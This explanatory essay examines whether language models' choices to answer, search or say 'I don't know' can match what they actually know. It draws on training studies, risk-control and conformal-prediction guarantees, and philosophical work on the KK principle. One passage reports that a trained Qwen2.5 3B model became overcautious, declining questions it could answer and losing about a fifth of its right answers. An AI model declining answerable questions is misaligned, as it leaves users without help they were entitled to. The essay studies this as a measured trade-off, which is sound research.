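Before training, Qwen2.5 3B replied "Yes" to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, these figures rose to 71% and 31%. Its d'type2 is now 1.02, slightly higher than those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it knows far less.

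The evolution strategy may matter less than the reward. Park and colleagues also tried GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a question and reinforces the better ones. It raised the 3B model's d'type2 to 0.87, most of the way to the evolution strategy's 1.02. The gap was larger on the 1.5B model, where the evolution strategy reached 0.93 and GRPO 0.70. The evolution strategy was also the only method that made the 3B model more accurate.

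The gains carried over to three other sets of factual questions, but the model's threshold for replying "Yes" didn't adapt to them. On NQ Open, a set of real search queries, the 3B model's d'type2 rose from 0.34 to 0.84, but the share of replies that matched its results fell from 83% to 62%. It answered only 23% of these questions correctly, and its published scores imply that about two thirds of its "Yes" replies came with a wrong answer, compared with 30% on TriviaQA. An agent that searched only after a "No" would therefore have made many more mistakes on NQ Open, even though its self-knowledge had improved.

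The same thing happened across languages. Training in English raised the 1.5B model's d'type2 in Chinese from 0.08 to 0.29, but the model still replied "Yes" to more than 90% of the Chinese questions it got wrong.

### Charging for searches, or showing when to skip them

OTC-PO, a method from 2025, discourages needless tool calls in the simplest way, by adding a term to the reward that favours right answers reached with fewer calls. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own method, AKBE, using a search engine for Wikipedia. *Multi-hop* questions require combining several facts, while *single-hop* questions usually need only one.

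| Qwen3-4B | Multi-hop: accuracy | Searches per question | Single-hop: accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 45.4% | 3.16 | 55.0% | 1.41 |
| OTC-PO | 41.3% | 2.06 | 54.9% | 1.02 |
| AKBE | 46.8% | 2.60 | 55.9% | 1.16 |

Chen and colleagues argue that a general penalty for searching teaches a model to search less even when it needs to search. The multi-hop results support this, since OTC-PO cut searches by a third and lost four percentage points of accuracy. But on single-hop questions, it cut searches by more than a quarter and lost almost no accuracy, which means many of the searches it cut were unnecessary.

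AKBE tries to find out which searches a model needs. During training, the model attempts each question several times with the search engine and eight times without it. The results determine which of its own attempts the model learns to imitate:

| | Right at least once without searching | Never right without searching |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at least once with search available** | A right answer without searching | The right answer with the fewest searches |
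| **Never right with search available** | A right answer without searching | None |

The method leaves the reward alone and adds a term to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ordinary loss − w × Σ log P(chosen attempt).

The extra term makes the chosen attempts more likely. A weight w of 0.05 worked best, and accuracy fell sharply when w was above 0.2. Without the examples that include searches, accuracy on multi-hop questions fell to 43.6%, lower than with ordinary training, because every remaining example trained the model not to search.

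Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 1.85 percentage points across seven question sets. That average gives Bamboogle, a very small set with the largest gain, as much weight as sets many times its size. Giving larger sets more weight reduces the gains to 1.4 points on multi-hop questions and 0.9 on single-hop questions. This is still a good result, since the slight improvement in accuracy came with 18% fewer searches.

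However, AKBE counts a question as within the model's knowledge if the model answers it correctly without searching in just one of eight attempts. Like pass@k, this test is lenient, and a question that the model gets right one time in ten passes it 57% of the time. Training then uses a lucky guess as an example to follow, although the model should have searched. The ordinary reward counteracts this, which may be why accuracy doesn't suffer. A stricter rule, such as six right answers out of eight, would fit the idea of a knowledge boundary better.

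Retesting the model throughout training also helps. When Chen and colleagues chose the examples in advance, using a model that had finished training, the new model searched less but was less accurate. Early in training, the new model couldn't answer some of the questions that the finished model could.

### Better reports or better decisions?

AKBE changes what a model does without asking for its confidence, while the two methods based on the Brier score improve the model's stated confidence without changing what it does. Damani and colleagues use the improved confidence to weight votes among several answers to a question, which makes the final answer more accurate. Wu, Liu and colleagues have a program compare the confidence with a threshold. Neither group shows that a model with better stated confidence declines more sensibly on its own, and the model failed in the one experiment where it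 had to apply a changing threshold itself.

Damani and colleagues also tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told the trained model never to abstain and measured only its stated confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, so training with this reward did little to calibrate its stated confidence. The researchers suspect that such rewards can also stop a model from attempting hard questions and so from improving at them.

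Park and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether better self-assessment changes decisions. They told their trained models to return "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, an instruction the models had never seen in training. A response counted as aligned if the model answered correctly or declined a question that it couldn't answer.

For Qwen2.5 3B, the share of aligned responses rose from 60% to 78%. About two thirds of this gain came from declining more questions, and the rest came from answering more questions correctly. The model also became too cautious. It got 51% of the questions right when it had to answer but only 41% when it could decline, so it lost roughly a fifth of its right answers.

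The 7B model improved less, from 60% to 67%, and the whole gain came from more correct answers. Sensible refusals stayed at about 10% of its responses after training, even though its d'type2 rose from 0.64 to 0.94.

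## Could the two boundaries ever coincide exactly?

The two boundaries already coincide exactly in some programs. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never attempts a question it can't answer or declines one it can, because the same lookup determines both whether it can answer and whether it does. A language model has no such list, so it has to estimate what it can do. Better training could make those estimates less overconfident and make the model act on them more consistently, but even a model without these faults would face some obstacles.

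### An exact line needs a pass mark

A model's real chance of answering a question correctly, p, varies by degrees, so its knowledge boundary is exact only for a given pass mark. Nothing about the model makes 0.9 a better pass mark than 0.95, and decisions that match the boundary perfectly at one mark will not match it at the other if any question has a p between the two.

These degrees come from differences in wording as well as from random sampling. With greedy decoding, a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so p would be 0 or 1 and no pass mark would be needed. But this boundary would run between exact strings of text. An extra word could change the answer, and a lucky guess at Weghorst would count as knowledge. If we test whether the model is also right with slightly different wording, we are again measuring a share of successes and need a pass mark.

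Once someone has chosen the mark, an exact match is possible in principle, provided that the model's estimates always fall on the right side of it. For questions close to the mark, though, nobody could realistically confirm that the model's decisions were right, or label the questions correctly for training, because measuring p precisely enough takes too many attempts. When p is about 0.9, estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 independent attempts at a single question, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes about 350,000. A set of tasks with no borderline cases avoids this problem, for example one that contains only very easy sums and requests for today's weather.

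### Guarantees for the average question

Perfect calibration doesn't ensure a match either. If a model is 90% confident on each of 100 questions, and would always get the same 90 right and the other 10 wrong, it is perfectly calibrated on them. But if it answers all 100, it answers ten questions that are outside its knowledge boundary.

*Risk-control* methods can limit such errors without improving the model's self-knowledge. The developer collects a *calibration set* of questions with known answers, similar to the ones the model will face. For each confidence threshold, they count the wrong answers given with confidence above it and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for chance variation in the sample. They choose the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping this limit below a target.

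Suppose the target is an error rate of 5%, and the developer wants 95% confidence of meeting it. A threshold with 300 answers above it passes if 8 of them are wrong but fails if 9 are, although 9 is only 3% of 300. A threshold with only 59 answers above it passes only if all of them are right. (Trying many thresholds on the same questions makes a lucky pass more likely, so the calculation has to allow for that too.)

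The resulting guarantee holds even if the model's confidence estimates are poor, though the model may then answer few questions or none. It covers the error rate among the answers, not the number of needless refusals. It also holds only if the new questions resemble those in the calibration set, which is a serious restriction. For instance, the version of Qwen2.5 3B that Park and colleagues trained was much less reliable after a "Yes" on NQ Open than on TriviaQA.

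*Conformal prediction* provides a similar guarantee for a range or set of answers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor predicting how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. In the *split conformal* version, the doctor fits a model to data from some past patients and sets others aside, say 99 of them. The doctor then measures the size of the model's error for each of the 99 and takes the 95th smallest. For a new patient, the range is the model's prediction plus or minus that amount. If the new patient comes from the same population, the model's error for them is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the range has a 95% chance of containing the true result.

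This 95% is an average over patients. As Barber and colleagues point out, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older ones. If 5% of patients were under 25, the doctor could still reach 95% by being right about everyone else.

The average can also be misleading when a model uses conformal prediction to decide when to answer. On multiple-choice questions, the method gives a set of options that contains the right one 95% of the time. If the model answers only when the set has one option, and 200 out of 1,000 sets do, all 50 of the expected misses could be among those 200, and a quarter of the model's answers would be wrong.

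### Why nobody can guarantee each case

Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for each individual patient. Any method that did would have to give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient, except those whose exact characteristics have a positive probability of recurring. The data may contain nobody exactly like the new patient, and without assumptions, that patient could respond quite differently from everyone similar.

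Barber and colleagues then try a weaker requirement, 95% accuracy within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude solution is to give everyone a range wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time. The misses would then be 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fell within one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. They prove that essentially no method can meet the requirement with shorter ranges on average.

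Useful guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance, such as age bands, if there is enough data. There can be infinitely many groups if they are simple enough, but the data required grows with the number of measurements that define similarity. Suppose a developer wanted a guarantee for every large enough group of questions with similar activations, where similarity is defined by 4,096 activations and the questions have numerical answers. One of the paper's theorems, which concerns a slightly stronger guarantee, implies that with 2,047 or fewer labelled questions, the crude solution would be essentially the best available.

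Most tests of self-knowledge record only whether an answer is right or wrong. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves a related limit for such outcomes: any confidence interval for the individual probability that is valid without assumptions about the data's distribution must have a minimum length. Two hypothetical models show why there must be some limit. One has an 80% chance of being right on every question. The other gets the same 80% of questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, with no visible pattern. If researchers see only one attempt at each question, the two models produce the same kind of data. Yet with a pass mark of 0.9, the first model's knowledge boundary contains no questions and the second's contains 80% of them.

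Researchers can distinguish these two models by asking each question many times, which a doctor can't do with a patient. But they also need an answer key, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

These results limit only what anyone can guarantee from data alone. Methods that assume similar questions have similar chances of success can approach a guarantee for each individual question as the data grows, provided the assumption holds. A model could still make the right decision on every question, even if nobody could prove beforehand that it would.

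### When assessing a task changes it

Wang and colleagues define the knowledge boundary by what a model can do through reasoning, so a problem that it reliably solves after long reasoning was inside the boundary before it started. The surest way for the model to find this out is to attempt the problem, as some reasoning models did when researchers asked only for their confidence. But then the assessment can't save the model any work, because it has already attempted the problem.

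A quicker assessment must account for a boundary that moves as the context grows. Useful information can bring a task inside the boundary, and a misleading search result or a mistake in the model's reasoning can put the task back outside. So the question of whether the two boundaries match only makes sense for a particular moment.

A written assessment adds to the context and may change what the model does next. Cheng and colleagues found that just asking a model whether it needs a tool can change whether it calls one. People can have a similar problem. In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow discuss the idea that we find out whether we believe there will be a third world war by considering whether there will be one. They acknowledge that weighing the evidence could create a belief we didn't have when asked, or undermine one we did.

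A language model could avoid this problem. A probe can read a model's activations without adding anything to its context, and a model could base its decision on the same activations without writing an assessment. That would leave the boundary where it was, though the estimate might be less accurate than one based on an attempt.

Even an accurate assessment of whether a model knows an answer may lose more points than it saves. Suppose each search deducts 0.1 points and always finds the answer, each assessment deducts 0.05 points, and the model already knows 40% of the answers. If the model assesses every question and searches only when necessary, it loses 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.11 points per question on average. It would lose only 0.10 by searching every time, so it does better if it doesn't try to match its decisions to its knowledge.

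### Does knowing include knowing that one knows?

Philosophers have long debated whether people can always recognise their own knowledge. The *KK principle* holds that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. A weaker version holds only that they are in a position to know this, since they may never have thought about it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* describes how the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle for a very strong concept of knowledge. Knowledge in this sense requires evidence so conclusive that no further inquiry could give a reason to stop believing. Learning that one didn't know something would be a reason to stop believing it, so the evidence must rule that out too.

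The KK principle looks less plausible if knowledge is a true belief that comes from a reliable process, because people may know nothing about the process. In *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013), Timothy Williamson recalls the example of a student who answers history questions correctly but thinks he is guessing, because he has forgotten ever studying the subject. Some philosophers would deny that this student knows the answers, but Williamson has another argument against KK that doesn't depend on such cases.

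Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, restates this argument using Williamson's character Mr Magoo. Magoo is looking at a distant tree that is 100 inches tall, and his estimates of its height can be off by an inch. The argument has these premises:

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. If the tree is one inch taller than some height, Magoo doesn't know that it isn't that height. He could too easily have made the same judgment about the slightly shorter tree. This is the *margin for error*.
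3. Magoo knows that premise 2 is true.
4. Magoo knows what follows from the things he knows.
5. If Magoo knows something about the tree's height, he knows that he knows it.

By premise 5, Magoo knows that he knows the tree isn't 0 inches tall. By premise 2, he wouldn't know this if the tree were 1 inch tall. He can therefore conclude that it isn't 1 inch tall. The same reasoning then rules out 2 inches, 3 inches and so on, until Magoo "knows" that the tree isn't 100 inches tall. But it is 100 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. At least one premise must be wrong, and Williamson rejects premise 5, the KK principle.

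*Taking a chance on KK* (Goodman and Salow, 2017) explains the conflict in terms of nearby possibilities. Suppose a belief counts as knowledge only if it would also be true in every situation close to the actual one. Then knowing that one knows requires the belief to be true in every situation close to those situations too. This is a stricter condition, because a situation can be close to one of them without being close to the actual one. In Magoo's case, each further level of knowing that he knows requires another inch of margin.

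A person can know something even when their evidence makes it very unlikely that they know it. Williamson imagines three positions in a row, where someone at one position can't rule out being at an adjacent one. A person at the left end knows that they aren't at the right end. But they might be in the middle, for all they know, and there they wouldn't know this. If all the positions are equally likely beforehand, the probability, on this person's evidence, that they know they aren't at the right end is only 1/2. If there are 99 middle positions, and the person at the left end can't rule out any of them, the probability falls to 1/100. An agent that answered only when it thought it probably knew the answer could therefore decline to state something it knew.

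### Moving the margin to the estimate

Dutant replies by rejecting premise 2, building on work by Joseph Halpern. He argues that what Magoo can know depends on his estimate as well as on the tree. Suppose the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo estimates 99. Since he is never off by more than an inch, the tree can't be 101 inches tall, and Magoo can know this even though the true height is only an inch less. Dutant therefore proposes a margin based on the estimate instead. If Magoo estimates one inch more than some height, he doesn't know that the tree isn't that height.

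With this change, the chain of reasoning never starts. Magoo knows the tree isn't 0 inches tall, so he can infer that his estimate isn't 1 inch. But a tree he estimates at 2 inches could still be 1 inch tall, so he can't rule out a height of 1 inch.

On Dutant's account, KK holds only if Magoo is perfectly aware of his own estimate. If Magoo estimates that the tree is 100 inches tall, he knows that it isn't 98. But if he can also be wrong by an inch about what his estimate is, then for all he can tell he estimated 99, and with that estimate he wouldn't have known that the tree isn't 98 inches tall.

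### What would have to be true of a language model?

Williamson's argument applies to a language model only if the model has states that count as beliefs and knowledge. Philosophers disagree about whether carrying accurate information is enough for an internal state to count as either.

There would also have to be a series of cases in which the model can't tell each one from the next. That seems plausible, since names range from very famous to very obscure and the model has no obvious way to detect exactly where its recall stops being reliable. A program that only looks up entries in a list has no such series.

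Another condition is that what the model knows can differ from what it believes about its knowledge. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, objects that Williamson's argument succeeds only if a person's state and their beliefs about it could be completely disconnected, even after ideal reflection. Srinivasan, in *Are We Luminous?*, defends the margin for error against such critics. A disconnection is easy to accept for current language models, whether or not it is possible in people. In the Volvo B58 example, a probe identified the right manufacturer although the model itself favoured BMW.

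Finally, the model would have to know its own margin for error and draw the right conclusions from it. Current models can't do this reliably, but that is no defence of the KK principle. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson argues that if the principle fails even for an ideal reasoner, we can hardly expect it to hold for us.

A practical version of the problem arises even if the model has no knowledge. Suppose the pass mark is 0.9 and the model's estimates of p can be off by 0.05 in either direction. To guarantee that it never answers a question outside its boundary, the model must answer only when its estimate is at least 0.95. It will then wrongly decline a question whose p is 0.92 if it estimates p at 0.90. Training can reduce the estimation errors, but unless it removes them, the model can eliminate one kind of wrong decision near the boundary only by making more of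 the other.

Even if KK were true, it wouldn't guarantee a match, because it covers only what one knows. Someone who is wrongly sure that Memphis Depay scored the goal doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they don't know it.

A match also doesn't require KK. The student who thinks he is guessing might write down exactly the answers he has retained and leave the other questions blank. His decisions would match his knowledge, although he couldn't tell that they did.

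### A match within a tolerance

A developer can still aim for a match within stated limits. For example, they could set the pass mark at 0.9 and ignore decisions on questions where p is between 0.85 and 0.95. They could then test the claim that a model makes the wrong decision on at most 5% of a company's customer questions, with thinking switched on and a particular search engine available. Estimating p to within five percentage points takes about 140 attempts per question instead of 3,500. If the developer tested 300 randomly chosen questions and found at most 8 wrong decisions, they could be 95% confident in the claim, apart from any errors in the estimates of p. They would have to repeat the test if the model, the search engine or the kinds of questions changed.

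Such a tolerance often lowers the average score only slightly, because answering and abstaining are almost equally good near the threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, the threshold is a 0.9 chance of success. Answering a question with a 0.88 chance then loses 0.2 points on average, while answering one with a 0.3 chance loses 6.

The tolerance has to be smaller when mistakes are more serious. If a wrong answer loses 99 points, the threshold is 0.99, and answering a question with a 0.94 chance of success loses 5 points on average. A tolerance of half a percentage point would limit the average loss to 0.5 points for any question within the tolerance, but measuring a chance of 0.99 that precisely takes about 1,500 attempts per question.
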